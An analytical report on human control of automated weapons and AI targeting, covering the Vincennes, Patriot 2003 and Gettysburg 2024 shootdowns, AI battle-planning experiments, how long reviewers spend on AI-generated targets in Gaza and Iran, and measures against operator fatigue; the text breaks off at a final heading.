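Even an alert operator has trouble knowing when to overrule very reliable software. Suppose the software labels tracks correctly 99% of the time, the operator judging alone is right 90% of the time, and the two make mistakes independently. They will disagree on about 108 of every 1,000 tracks. The software will be right on about 99 of these and the operator on about 9. An operator who always insisted on their own view would correct 9 errors and introduce 99, so without further evidence the best policy is to defer to the software every time.

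The operator can improve on that policy only with evidence strong enough to outweigh odds of 11 to 1. A vague feeling that a track looks friendly is not enough, but a call from an airbase that one of its aircraft is returning with a broken transponder probably is, if it reaches the operator before the missile is launched.

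## Shootdowns of friendly and civilian aircraft

Evidence that an aircraft is harmless helps only if it reaches the person deciding whether to fire. In 1988, 2003 and 2024, American crews shot down aircraft that posed no threat to them. Inquiries and first-hand accounts show what the crews saw and believed and, in the two naval cases, who knew that the aircraft was not a threat.

### Seven minutes aboard the USS Vincennes

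On 3 July 1988 the USS Vincennes, a cruiser with the Aegis system, was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz. Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus bound for Dubai, took off 27 minutes late from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian fighters also used. The Vincennes shot it down seven minutes later, killing all 290 people on board.

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) compares the crew's testimony with the ship's data tapes. Times are in GMT and distances in nautical miles.

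| Time | The aircraft, according to the tapes | What the crew did |
|---|---|---|
| 0647 | 47 miles away, 900 feet | Labelled it "unknown assumed enemy", as standing orders required for any track from Iran |
| 0650 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet | Reported a military IFF code and a possible F-14 fighter |
| 0651 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | Told headquarters they would fire at 20 miles unless it turned away |
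| 0652 | 22 miles, 9,200 feet | Kept sending warnings; the captain let it pass 20 miles without firing |
| 0653 | 16 miles, 11,230 feet | Began telling the captain that it was descending |
| 0654:05 | About 12 miles, 12,400 feet | The captain turned the firing key |
| 0654:43 | 8 miles, 13,500 feet | The first missile hit |

Captain Will Rogers had about 3 minutes 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire, and he spent much of it on the gunboats. A shell had jammed in one of his two main guns. To keep the other pointed at the boats, the ship turned so hard at 30 knots that books and equipment fell off the consoles.

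Rogers had therefore left the air picture to a trusted officer on his left, who was also responsible for air defence across the wider force and for voice reports to headquarters. A less experienced officer had taken over the ship's own air-defence desk. During the firing sequence, he repeatedly pressed "engage" when he first had to select a weapon, and he found the right button three seconds after Rogers had turned the key.

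The large screen in front of Rogers showed the track's position, course and speed, along with an "F-14" tag that an operator had typed in. It could not show altitude as it changed. The smaller console read-outs could show this, but Rogers usually relied on his operators to read them.

### Where the F-14 came from

The identification supervisor saw a code in Mode II, which only military aircraft use, and the crew had been told that Iranian F-14s used that code. Flight 655, an Airbus airliner, had no Mode II equipment. The supervisor's IFF indicator received replies from a set distance, which did not change as a track moved. He left the distance set to Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds after selecting the airliner. Atmospheric conditions carried radio signals unusually far that morning, so he probably picked up the code from a military aircraft on the ground. The ship's main computer matched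 replies to tracks correctly and never recorded a Mode II code for Flight 655.

The crew had good reasons to expect a fighter. Intelligence reports had warned of an attack around the 4 July weekend, and Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas. Six of the eight F-14 patrols listed for the previous eight days had flown in the morning, when Flight 655 was the only airliner due to leave.

Several other signs were much weaker than they seemed. The aircraft did not respond to repeated warnings, but a briefing for ships arriving in the Gulf had said that commercial aircraft would not answer on the military distress frequency. The ship addressed its warnings on the civil frequency to an "unknown aircraft" or "unidentified aircraft", which a pilot might not have recognised as his own. Rogers also thought it suspicious that the aircraft was three or four miles from the centre of its air corridor.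 The corridor was 20 miles wide, but the large display showed it as a single line.

Some people suspected an airliner. One officer jumped up and said "possible COMAIR", meaning commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him. Two sailors on the frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, later said they had identified the track as a regular airline flight and told their tactical action officer, who did not remember hearing it. The frigate's captain judged the aircraft no threat to his own ship and turned his attention to an Iranian patrol plane.

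### The climbing aircraft that the crew reported as descending

Flight 655 climbed from take-off until the missiles hit it. Rogers received correct altitudes until the aircraft was about 15 miles away. In the last 20 to 30 seconds before he decided to fire, he heard that it was descending. These reports came mainly from the tactical information coordinator, who was calling out updates whenever the voice circuit was free. The coordinator's own read-out would have shown the altitude increasing.

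A Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which someone convinced that an attack is under way unconsciously distorts the evidence to fit that belief. This is plausible, but they inferred the distortion mainly from the mistake it was supposed to explain, which is the kind of circular reasoning Flach warned about.

The investigation also suggested that the coordinator may have made a simpler mistake, either calling out distances that others took for altitudes or confusing the two numbers on his screen. The figures fit this well. At 12 miles the aircraft was at 12,370 feet, so "twelve, eleven, ten" could have been either its distance in miles or its altitude in thousands of feet. Someone who confused them would think the aircraft was losing 1,000 feet per mile, which is the rate the coordinator reported. But he testified that he had reported a falling altitude,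 and three others supported him, though perhaps not independently.

Some memories were certainly of moments after the shot. One supervisor remembered the aircraft at 7,800 feet and 6 miles away. The aircraft was at about that height 33 seconds after the missile hit, as it fell into the sea.

A later explanation is that a track number was reused. The Vincennes first labelled the airliner track 4474, while the Sides labelled it 4131. The computers matched the two tracks and kept 4131. About three minutes later, the British destroyer HMS Manchester gave the number 4474 to a friendly jet more than 100 miles away. Anyone on the Vincennes who typed in the old number would then have seen the jet's altitude and speed instead of the airliner's.

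One operator did call up track 4474 for five seconds, when that jet was flying at 448 knots. Witnesses later remembered the airliner flying at 445 to 450 knots, although its real speed was about 380. The investigation concluded that no track "crossover" had occurred, on the grounds that no two aircraft had shared the number 4131, but this does not rule out someone looking up 4474.

The timing is a bigger problem for this explanation. The computer dropped the second 4474 about 40 seconds after the operator looked at it, and on the investigation's timeline this was before Rogers began to receive wrong altitudes. The reused number may explain the speed people remembered but is unlikely to explain the final reports of a descent.

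The officers who reviewed the investigation disagreed about how much those reports mattered. General George Crist, the regional commander, thought the last one "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it was decisive. More than two minutes earlier, Rogers had announced that he intended to fire, so the false reports of a descent cannot have been his original reason. But he then waited, partly because the aircraft was not emitting fighter radar signals, and the reports may have ended his doubts.

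### An order that launched a Patriot missile

Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq in 2003. On 23 March they hit a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. Hawley writes that the system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and that the rules allowed the battery to fire in self-defence. A British inquiry found that the Tornado's IFF had probably failed and that the battery's crew had about a minute to decide.

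Commanders then wanted another check before any launch. They left the system in automatic mode but had batteries put their launchers on standby so that they could not fire. Everything else needed for an automatic launch was still in place.

On 2 April, electromagnetic interference created a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant them to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. He either didn't know they were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure.

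The interceptor was launched at a ballistic missile that did not exist. Near the end of its flight, the interceptor switched on its seeker, found a US Navy F-18 and destroyed it, killing the pilot. Hawley doubts that the launch crew knew for certain they had engaged an aircraft. A better way to identify aircraft would not have helped them, because they saw a track labelled as a missile and would have had to suspect that the missile did not exist.

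The standby rule was meant to give humans more control, but under it an order to prepare had the effect of an order to fire. An operator who had to approve each target by number would at least have known that approving one would cause a launch.

### Hawley's diagnosis

Hawley led the US Army's study of the human factors behind the shootdowns. He concluded that the Army had trusted the system naively, prepared its crews badly and failed to accept that supervising automation is a different job from controlling a weapon by hand. In his view, the crews did what the Army had trained them to do.

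He traces the problem to the Gulf War of 1991, when Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi Scud missiles made the Army complacent, despite anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft. After the war, the Army staffed Patriot with less experienced crews and cut their training. Crews earned certification by completing drills correctly, which did not show whether they would notice when the computer was wrong.

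Hawley had warned the Army about automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper, so he had a stake in being proved right. But a senior technical specialist on the Army's investigating team told him that he had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in 2003. His prediction was about how people would use automation, and it could not have helped a crew recognize that a particular missile track came from interference.

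After the second shootdown, the US Air Force barred Patriot batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often leaves too little time to ask for permission. Patriot fired no more missiles in that campaign, so the rule was never tested against an attack. The Army later improved the training, but Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar mistakes still occurred in tests, especially when events didn't follow the script.

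### USS Gettysburg and the returning fighters

The cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea early on 22 December 2024, local time. The ship was in charge of air and missile defence for the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman and its escorts, according to the U.S. Navy's *Gettysburg Holds At-Sea Change of Command Ceremony* (2025). The Navy released a heavily redacted report of its investigation a year later. Marine Corps Times gives the fullest account of the timing, in GMT.

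| Time, 21 December | Event |
|---|---|
| About 5 p.m. | The Truman launches strikes on Houthi forces in Yemen |
| About 6 to 9 p.m. | Link 16, the data network that connects ships and jets, goes down |
| Later that evening | The Houthis respond sooner than expected, and commanders reassign some jets to air defence |
| 11:25 to 11:26 p.m. | The Gettysburg fires one missile at each of two returning F/A-18s |
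| Until about 11:30 p.m. | The battle watch captain gives no order to cease fire |

TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)* quotes an official who said the strike group had shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones that night. The Gettysburg's crew mistook the returning jets for more cruise missiles.

Several sources of information failed at about the same time. As the jets came back, the watch was changing in the combat information centre, where the crew tracks aircraft and controls weapons. A helicopter landing reduced the ship's radar coverage until shortly before the shots. The IFF system and the radar on an early-warning aircraft overhead both malfunctioned, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025).

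The Washington Times (2025) reported that the new watch did not know about the IFF fault. Link 16 had started working again about two hours earlier but had been unreliable for weeks. The displays showed the jets as "unknown" instead of "friendly", and the crew believed every friendly aircraft had already landed.

The missing IFF replies made this belief more dangerous. Suppose, for illustration, that a working IFF system gets a reply from 99 of every 100 friendly jets. A missile never replies, so silence is 100 times as likely from a missile as from a friendly jet. If a faulty system gets a reply from only half the friendly jets, silence is just twice as likely from a missile. Operators who don't know about the fault will treat silence as almost conclusive evidence of a missile, even though it is now weak evidence.

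The crew of the first jet watched the missile climb and assumed it was aimed at a drone. When it turned towards them, they ejected, and both survived. The second crew tried to outrun the missile fired at them, and it passed one or two aircraft lengths behind their jet. The Gettysburg also targeted a third jet but did not fire.

The strike group's legal officer noticed friendly tracks where the display had shown a cruise missile, and a voice on the radio said "Stop shooting at us," but the battle watch captain did not order a cease-fire for almost five minutes. The delay left the third jet at risk, though it did not cause the loss of the first, because both missiles were launched within about a minute. It shows that people may know a shot was wrong before anyone with authority stops further firing.

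The Gettysburg had taken no part in planning the night's strikes, and members of its watch team did not understand when the jets would leave or how they would return. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the cruiser had operated with the strike group on only seven of the previous 45 days. A planned ten-day exercise for the whole group had lasted two days because the Navy was short of refuelling ships.

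### How the cases compare

| | Vincennes, 1988 | Patriot, 2003 | Gettysburg, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | About 3 minutes 40 seconds for the captain | About a minute for the Tornado; probably little for a supposed ballistic missile | Decision time not public; both shots within about a minute |
| Load | Gun battle, crowded voice circuits, violent turns | Long quiet periods, then sudden alarm | Recent attack, watch change, helicopter landing |
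| Awareness | Took a climbing airliner for a descending fighter | Director did not know, or forgot, that the batteries were in automatic mode | Thought all friendly jets had landed; new watch unaware of the IFF fault |
| Automation | Computer tracked correctly; people added the F-14 label | Software misclassified both targets and launched automatically at the second | Crew relied too much on the ship's technology |
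| Equipment | Sensors worked, but the IFF indicator and displays misled people | False track from interference; the Tornado's IFF probably failed | Faults in IFF and Link 16 |

Both captains authorised their shots, so requiring a human decision did not prevent either attack. The automatic launch at the F-18 was the only one of these shots that nobody meant to order.

Lack of time only partly explains the shootdown of Flight 655. Rogers could not have investigated every doubt about the aircraft, but the officer advising him could have checked its altitude at a glance on the console in front of him. Crist criticised the officer for not doing so.

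In 2026, the United States lost three F-15E fighters over Kuwait and an F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz, and friendly fire was again a suspected cause. Only an inquiry with access to recordings and witnesses could establish what any air-defence crew saw or believed, and whether these losses resemble the earlier cases.

### Was faulty equipment to blame?

Equipment faults explain why the Gettysburg's displays did not show the jets as friendly, but they don't fully explain the decision to fire, because an unknown aircraft is not necessarily an enemy. IFF and Link 16 had been failing for weeks, yet other jets had landed safely that night. The faults became far more dangerous once the crew no longer expected friendly aircraft.

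The Aviationist reports that no mechanical failures contributed to the shootdown. This is hard to reconcile with the faults described in the same article, or with the $55 million the Navy has since spent correcting problems in Aegis. TWZ quotes the investigation as criticising the captain's decision partly because IFF and Link 16 were in poor condition. A captain who knows his equipment is unreliable should demand more evidence before firing.

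The Vincennes is the strongest case of a shootdown that broken equipment does not explain, because the ship's radar and computer gave correct data throughout. But some of the equipment was badly designed. The IFF indicator let the supervisor assign another aircraft's code to the airliner, and the large display did not show altitude. Crowe recommended that the display show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.

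### Were training and command to blame?

The Vincennes had the Navy's highest readiness ratings, although it had missed two exercises because it deployed early. In one exercise that May, 17 aircraft simulated an attack. The crew told friend from enemy mainly by Mode IV, a military IFF signal that airliners do not send, so the cue they practised with could not help them recognise Flight 655.

Poor training better explains the Patriot and Gettysburg shootdowns. Patriot crews had not learned to question the system. The Gettysburg's problem was partly collective, because even an expert watch team needs to know how its own carrier's jets will return. Business Insider reported that investigators thought tiredness might have played a role.

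Senior commanders created many of these conditions. They gave the order to presume that every track from Iran was an enemy, kept Patriot in automatic mode with its launchers on standby, and sent the Gettysburg away from the group it was supposed to protect. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander responsible for the Truman group, wrote that he had failed to assess the total risk properly.

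The Navy still put most of the blame on the Gettysburg's captain. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025) reports that investigators called his decision "neither reasonable nor prudent" but also found people up and down the chain of command partly responsible. The summary in U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) cites too little joint training, poor cohesion across the group and a "lack of forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning that people did not challenge a mistaken decision firmly enough. On the Vincennes, an officer did suggest that the aircraft might be an airliner, but the only response was a raised hand.

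### Judging a decision after the outcome is known

The official verdicts on the two captains are hard to reconcile. Rogers's ship had accurate data showing that the aircraft was climbing and had no military code, yet the 1988 investigation found no negligence. Investigators condemned the decision of the Gettysburg's captain even though his equipment was faulty.

Crowe judged Rogers by "what was in his mind at the time", while the later investigation judged the captain against the "totality of information available" to him. An inquiry that uses the first standard can excuse almost any sincere mistake, while one that uses the second can blame a captain for facts that someone else on the ship knew but never told him. An inquiry needs to ask both what the captain believed and why better information did not reach him.

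The second standard is especially open to the hindsight that Dekker objects to. Hawley sees an obvious example in the Army's board of inquiry, which recommended reprimanding the Patriot tactical director because it thought there had been enough evidence to abort the missile after launch.

To guard against hindsight, one can check whether anyone reached the right conclusion before the outcome was known. The officer on the Vincennes who said "possible COMAIR" did, and Rogers confirmed that he had acknowledged the report. The accounts of sailors on the Sides are weaker evidence because they were given after the sailors learned that the aircraft was an airliner. The tapes are the best evidence because they recorded the rising altitude before Rogers turned the key. Hindsight cannot explain why nobody corrected the report that the aircraft was descending, though it may exaggerate how obvious it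 was that the aircraft was an airliner.

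## When AI produces targets and plans faster than people can check them

The captain of the Vincennes had under four minutes to judge one aircraft, because in air defence the approaching aircraft sets the deadline. Staff who plan air strikes increasingly run short of time because software can now produce targets and plans faster than anyone can read them. A building on a target list doesn't move, so the time pressure on its reviewers comes mainly from the speed of the software and from commanders who want to use its output.

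Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, points out that automated air defences complete engagements by themselves, but only within narrow limits that people set in advance. Targeting software, by contrast, helps to decide what should count as a target, a decision people used to make themselves. Under British doctrine, a legal adviser considers whether a strike would be lawful, and a policy adviser considers whether it would be wise. No fixed rule determines whether a strike is wise, so a reviewer can't judge that at a glance.

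### The Air Force's DASH experiments

The US Air Force has tested how fast such software can work in a series of experiments called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). In the second experiment, in the summer of 2025, six companies and one military team built tools to choose the best available weapon for a target that someone had already identified. The US Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that the tools answered in under ten seconds and produced 30 times as many options as people working alone. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour.

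After two weeks of development, the tools were about as accurate as the people. In one case, 70% of the recommendations were valid, and the Air Force says a single change to the algorithm would have raised this to more than 90%. At 70%, a batch of 6,000 recommendations would contain 1,800 invalid ones, and at 90% it would still contain 600.

In DASH 3, held in September 2025, people and software each had to produce a whole course of action, such as a plan to move aircraft from a damaged base or protect a drifting ship. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that people took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans were viable and tactically valid. The software took less than a minute, and 97% of the best system's plans met the same standard.

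Colonel John Ohlund, who ran the experiment, gave several reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. Most participants knew air operations, but the problems also involved ships, space and electronic warfare. They had to absorb about 20 pages of briefing, and the organisers deliberately put them under stress. Many forgot or misremembered what they had read. The company with the best system had reformatted all the briefing data so its software could use it. Also, neither article gives a score for the best human team or for the other tools, so the comparison is between the best machine and people in general.

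Producing courses of action is only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's planning model. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operations. The simulation couldn't fully represent weather, so staff announced airfield closures and delays manually.

Neither article reports how many bad plans the operators caught, and this is the most important omission. The Air Force says that humans still make the final decision. To test that claim, it would have to mix known bad plans with good ones and count how many of the bad ones the operators rejected. Researchers collected workload data in DASH 2, but the published account gives no figures. One DASH 3 participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, said that some of the AI's plans were "about 80% solutions" and that this increased her trust in it. Her reaction makes sense if operators reliably find and fix the other 20%.

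The headline speeds also exclude the time spent checking. If software writes a plan in one minute and an officer needs ten minutes to check it, the job takes 11 minutes instead of 19. That is about 40% faster, compared with the "up to 90%" that the Air Force reports for producing the plan.

### What one reviewer can get through

If software produces 6,000 options an hour, one reviewer has 0.6 seconds for each, about enough time to react to a light. If each option takes a minute to review, an hour of output takes 100 person-hours. A single reviewer would clear 60 options an hour, and the backlog would grow by 5,940 every hour until the software stopped.

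Nobody needs to read all 6,000 plans, because a commander needs only one good plan per problem. The 6,000 covered about 20 problems, with roughly 300 alternatives for each. A reviewer could spend three minutes on each of 20 chosen plans and finish within an hour. But every entry on a target list needs its own check, because each may lead to a separate strike.

Staff can cut the number of options in several ways:

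| | Options a person reads | Time at one minute each |
|---|---|---|
| Read everything | 6,000 | 100 hours |
| Filter out 95% by fixed rules | 300 | 5 hours |
| Check a random 5% | 300 | 5 hours |
| Read the three highest-ranked for each problem | 60 | 1 hour |

A filter discards options that break a rule, such as a plan that assigns an aircraft without enough fuel to reach the target. Software does this faster and more consistently than people. But if the database wrongly lists an airfield as closed, the operator never sees the good plans that depended on it. A filter also passes any mistake that its rules don't cover. If it checks a target against the same outdated record that produced the target, it will find no conflict.

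Random sampling estimates how many options are bad but does not identify all of them. If a reviewer checks a random 300 of the 6,000 options and finds nothing wrong, the true rate of bad options is probably below 1%, but that could still mean up to 60 bad options. If only ten were bad, a 5% sample would miss all ten about 60% of the time. Sampling is therefore a reasonable way to judge a system before using it, but it does not protect a person whose name or house is outside the sample.

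When software ranks options by estimated scores, the top option tends to be one it has overrated. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006. If 300 plans were equally good and their scores contained random errors with a standard deviation of 10 points, the top plan would score almost 29 points too high on average. The effect is smaller when the plans differ in quality, but it grows as the software generates more options. The top three may also be near-copies with the same flaw, and automation bias makes people less likely to look further down the list.

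### How well people check an AI agent's work

A short list protects people only if reviewers can recognise a bad item on it. The best recent evidence comes from civilian programming. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to write short Python functions with an AI agent, which is software that carries out a task by itself and returns finished work. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks didn't detect. The researchers had told participants that passing these checks did not guarantee correct code.

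Participants fixed the hidden defect in 10 of 36 tasks in the first round and, after seeing their results, in 18 of 35 in the second. In 79% of the tasks where they failed, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. A commander who asked reviewers whether they were sure would learn little from answers like these.

Skill seemed to help participants fix the hidden defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People who often used AI agents did no better than those who rarely did. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. They must have spent some of the extra time on the repair itself, so the difference doesn't prove that checking for longer finds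 more defects.

In other tasks, the code visibly failed the checks. These failures made people more careful only briefly, if at all. People fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from six people.

Targeting staff may check more carefully than these participants, because lives depend on the result. But they cannot test a strike beforehand the way a programmer can test a doubtful piece of code by running it. The participants also had several minutes for one short function.

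### Twenty seconds per target in Gaza

The most detailed public account of rapid target review comes from +972 Magazine and Local Call, two Israeli outlets that interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers in 2024. The officers described Lavender, a system that rated how likely people in Gaza were to belong to an armed group. It marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants early in the war that began in October 2023. One officer said he handled dozens of targets a day and spent about 20 seconds on each, mainly checking that the target was a man.

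One person could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks, at 20 seconds each. At ten minutes each, the review would take more than 6,000 hours. According to the officers, the army approved the system's use after staff checked a random sample of several hundred names and found that the system was right about 90% of the time. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake, and checking their sex could remove only the women among them.

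The Israel Defense Forces rejected this account. They said they do not use AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is a terrorist, and that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. They also said analysts must examine each target independently to confirm that an attack would be lawful. Outsiders can't see the records that would show how long those examinations took.

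Israeli officials have been more open about the number of targets. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the general staff, said in 2023 that the army used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that in the 2021 war a machine produced 100 a day. Another system, the Gospel, recommends buildings to attack. About four weeks into the later war, the army said its targeting directorate had identified more than 12,000 targets, or over 400 a day, but it didn't say how many came from software.

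### Maven and the war with Iran

The main American counterpart is the Maven Smart System, built by Palantir, which combines intelligence from many sources. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University reported in 2024 that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps hoped to use Maven to make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, and that about 20 people using it could match a targeting staff of more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If 20 people met that hourly goal and shared the decisions equally, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time.

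The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. Summers writes that Maven, running Anthropic's AI model Claude, helped generate and prioritise targets in the war. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* puts the total in the thousands, and The Washington Post (2026) quoted a description of AI tools that turn hours or days of work into seconds. There seems to be no public figure for how long people spent reviewing each target, comparable to the 20 seconds from Gaza, so nobody outside the military can tell how closely those targets were checked.

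Critics suspect that people didn't check AI's targets and plans closely enough. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that many analysts expect more errors as people get less time to review what AI recommends. On 16 September 2026, witnesses also warned members of Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

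The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists the five witnesses at that hearing, who came from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston. None was a serving official who could have described how the Pentagon reviews targets. The warning is consistent with the officers' account from Gaza and the programming experiment, but showing whether it was true of Iran would require records of real reviews.

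### The Minab school strike

Much of the argument about AI in this war concerns a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, which American forces hit on the first day. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian deaths, counts at least 157 people killed, most of them children. Iranian state media put the toll at 168 children and 14 adults.

The school building once belonged to a neighbouring naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Satellite images show that it became separate between 2013 and 2016, with its own fence, bright paint and playgrounds, according to Just Security, a law and policy journal. The Defense Intelligence Agency still listed it as a military target. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible. Officers at Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had created the target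 coordinates from the agency's outdated data.

The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that at least one analyst noticed the change and flagged it in 2019, using a digital tool that was not linked to the official target database. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated the database.

Cohen, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, reports for CNN that senior commanders bypassed software alerts that intelligence on possible targets was severely out of date. Two of his sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the alerts were part of the Pentagon's own platform for developing targets.

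None of this shows that AI caused the mistake. Officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to be responsible. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blames the people who gather intelligence and study satellite images, and says AI would be unlikely to make this error. Central Command declined to tell The Washington Post whether AI had played any part. The Arms Control Association calls AI's role unclear, but writes that the school was on an AI-generated target list, which is hard to reconcile with what the officials said.

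The full findings were still secret in July 2026. An officer from outside Central Command had submitted a report in April, but the administration had neither released it nor directly accepted blame (Associated Press, 2026). Lawmakers demanded the findings on 13 July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). CNN's sources said the military had not ordered the detailed intelligence review that normally follows such a strike. A US official replied that the independent investigation was meant to replace that review and had taken longer because the failures went back years. President Trump said that old intelligence or a mistake was possible but doubted that any report could be conclusive.

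Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that relying on outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions. More time per target might not have prevented that failure. A reviewer who spent an hour on the Minab entry but checked only the target database would still have seen the site listed as a naval facility. The 2019 note and recent satellite images contained evidence that could have stopped the strike, but they were outside the database. The alerts gave commanders a reason to look for that evidence.

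Following up such alerts takes staff time. If 100 of 1,000 targets carried an alert and each alert took half an hour to resolve, the work would take 50 person-hours. A commander in a hurry can avoid all of this work with a single decision to ignore the alerts.

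## Which measures help operators, and by how much

Most measures that help operators require time or people, so commanders in a hurry may skip them, as they reportedly skipped the alerts before the Minab strike. Rest and training take time before an attack, but getting a second opinion takes time during one and may come too late against a missile that leaves operators four seconds to respond.

### Breaks, rotation and sleep

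Mackworth's participants recovered completely after a half-hour break. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, detection stops falling after 20 to 35 minutes, and half of the decline happens in the first 15. Operators replaced every half-hour would therefore already have gone through most of the decline. Replacing them every 15 minutes would avoid about half of it, but a four-hour watch would then have 15 handovers instead of 7. Each new operator has to work out the situation again, and the Gettysburg was changing its watch as the American jets returned.

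How people spend a break may not matter much. In *Modulating break types induces divergent low band EEG processes during post-break improvement*, rest and exercise restored vigilance about equally. The Canadian defence report *Use of Vibrotactile Stimulation for Sustaining Attention of UAV Operators* (DRDC, 2014) lists rest breaks, direct supervision and feedback among the effective methods but warns that they may be impractical for drone crews.

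Sleep depends more on the watch schedule. On the destroyer Jason Dunham, sailors who worked three hours on and nine off slept about 6.5 hours a day, compared with 5.9 hours for those who worked six on and six off. But the first schedule needs four teams and the second only two, so the sailors who slept more also stood half as many hours of watch. On the Nimitz, sailors with fixed hours slept slightly less than those on the rotating schedule of five hours on and ten off.

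Skornyakov, Shattuck and colleagues made a fairer comparison in *Sleep and performance in simulated Navy watch schedules* (2017) by simulating two schedules that both need four teams: three hours on and nine off, and five on and fifteen off. Participants slept an average of 5.6 hours per watch day, and their vigilance worsened as the days went on. Vigilance varied more on the five-and-fifteen schedule, where the hours of work and sleep shift from day to day. Fixed hours therefore seem to make alertness steadier, but they don't make up for too little sleep.

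### Planting known targets

Many airports project pictures of guns and bombs into X-ray images of real bags, as *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* describes. Screeners then see threats more often and learn how well they are doing. Sonar operators, like baggage screeners, have very few real targets to find and usually get no feedback. In *Countering loss of vigilance in sonar watchstanding*, Mackie, Wylie and Smith (1994) ran four experiments on planting signals for sonar operators to find.

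Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested planted targets on students searching for letters. In one experiment, 32 people looked for a T or an O among similar shapes, and each letter appeared in a tenth of the displays. They found 68.0% of the targets in an ordinary session and 75.6% when the researchers scattered 50 planted targets among the 150 real displays and revealed the answer after each one. The share of targets that people never looked at fell from 17.8% to 12.5%. Planted targets did not significantly change how often people looked straight at a target and failed to recognise it.

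The benefit did not extend to other kinds of target. In another of the experiments, people who saw planted examples of only one letter got no better at finding the other. Operators who practise only on fast, low tracks may also get no better at noticing a slow drone.

Because false alarms did not increase, Becker and colleagues conclude that people became better at telling targets from other shapes. But false alarms were so rare that a change in criterion (how willing people are to report a target) would have been hard to detect. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, a meta-analysis, describes earlier experiments in which short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, made people more willing to report targets afterwards. If planted targets work this way, they could also increase false alarms on harder tasks.

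Planted targets may also be no better than having two people check each case. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that they had no advantage over this in simulated breast screening.

A planted track on a live weapons display could be dangerous, because the crew might fire at it or dismiss a real attack as a test. The software would have to block any launch at a planted track and reveal that it is fake within seconds.

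Planting errors in plans or target lists is safer if staff remove them before anyone acts. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests planting and removing errors this way in the output of AI agents, to check whether the people overseeing the agents notice. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) would also have reviewers record their own judgement before seeing the machine's. Neither paper reports a trial of these measures. A commander would also need many planted errors to estimate a reviewer's catch rate precisely, because a reviewer who catches 16 out of 20 could plausibly have a true rate anywhere from 58% to 92%.

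### Alarms that people still believe

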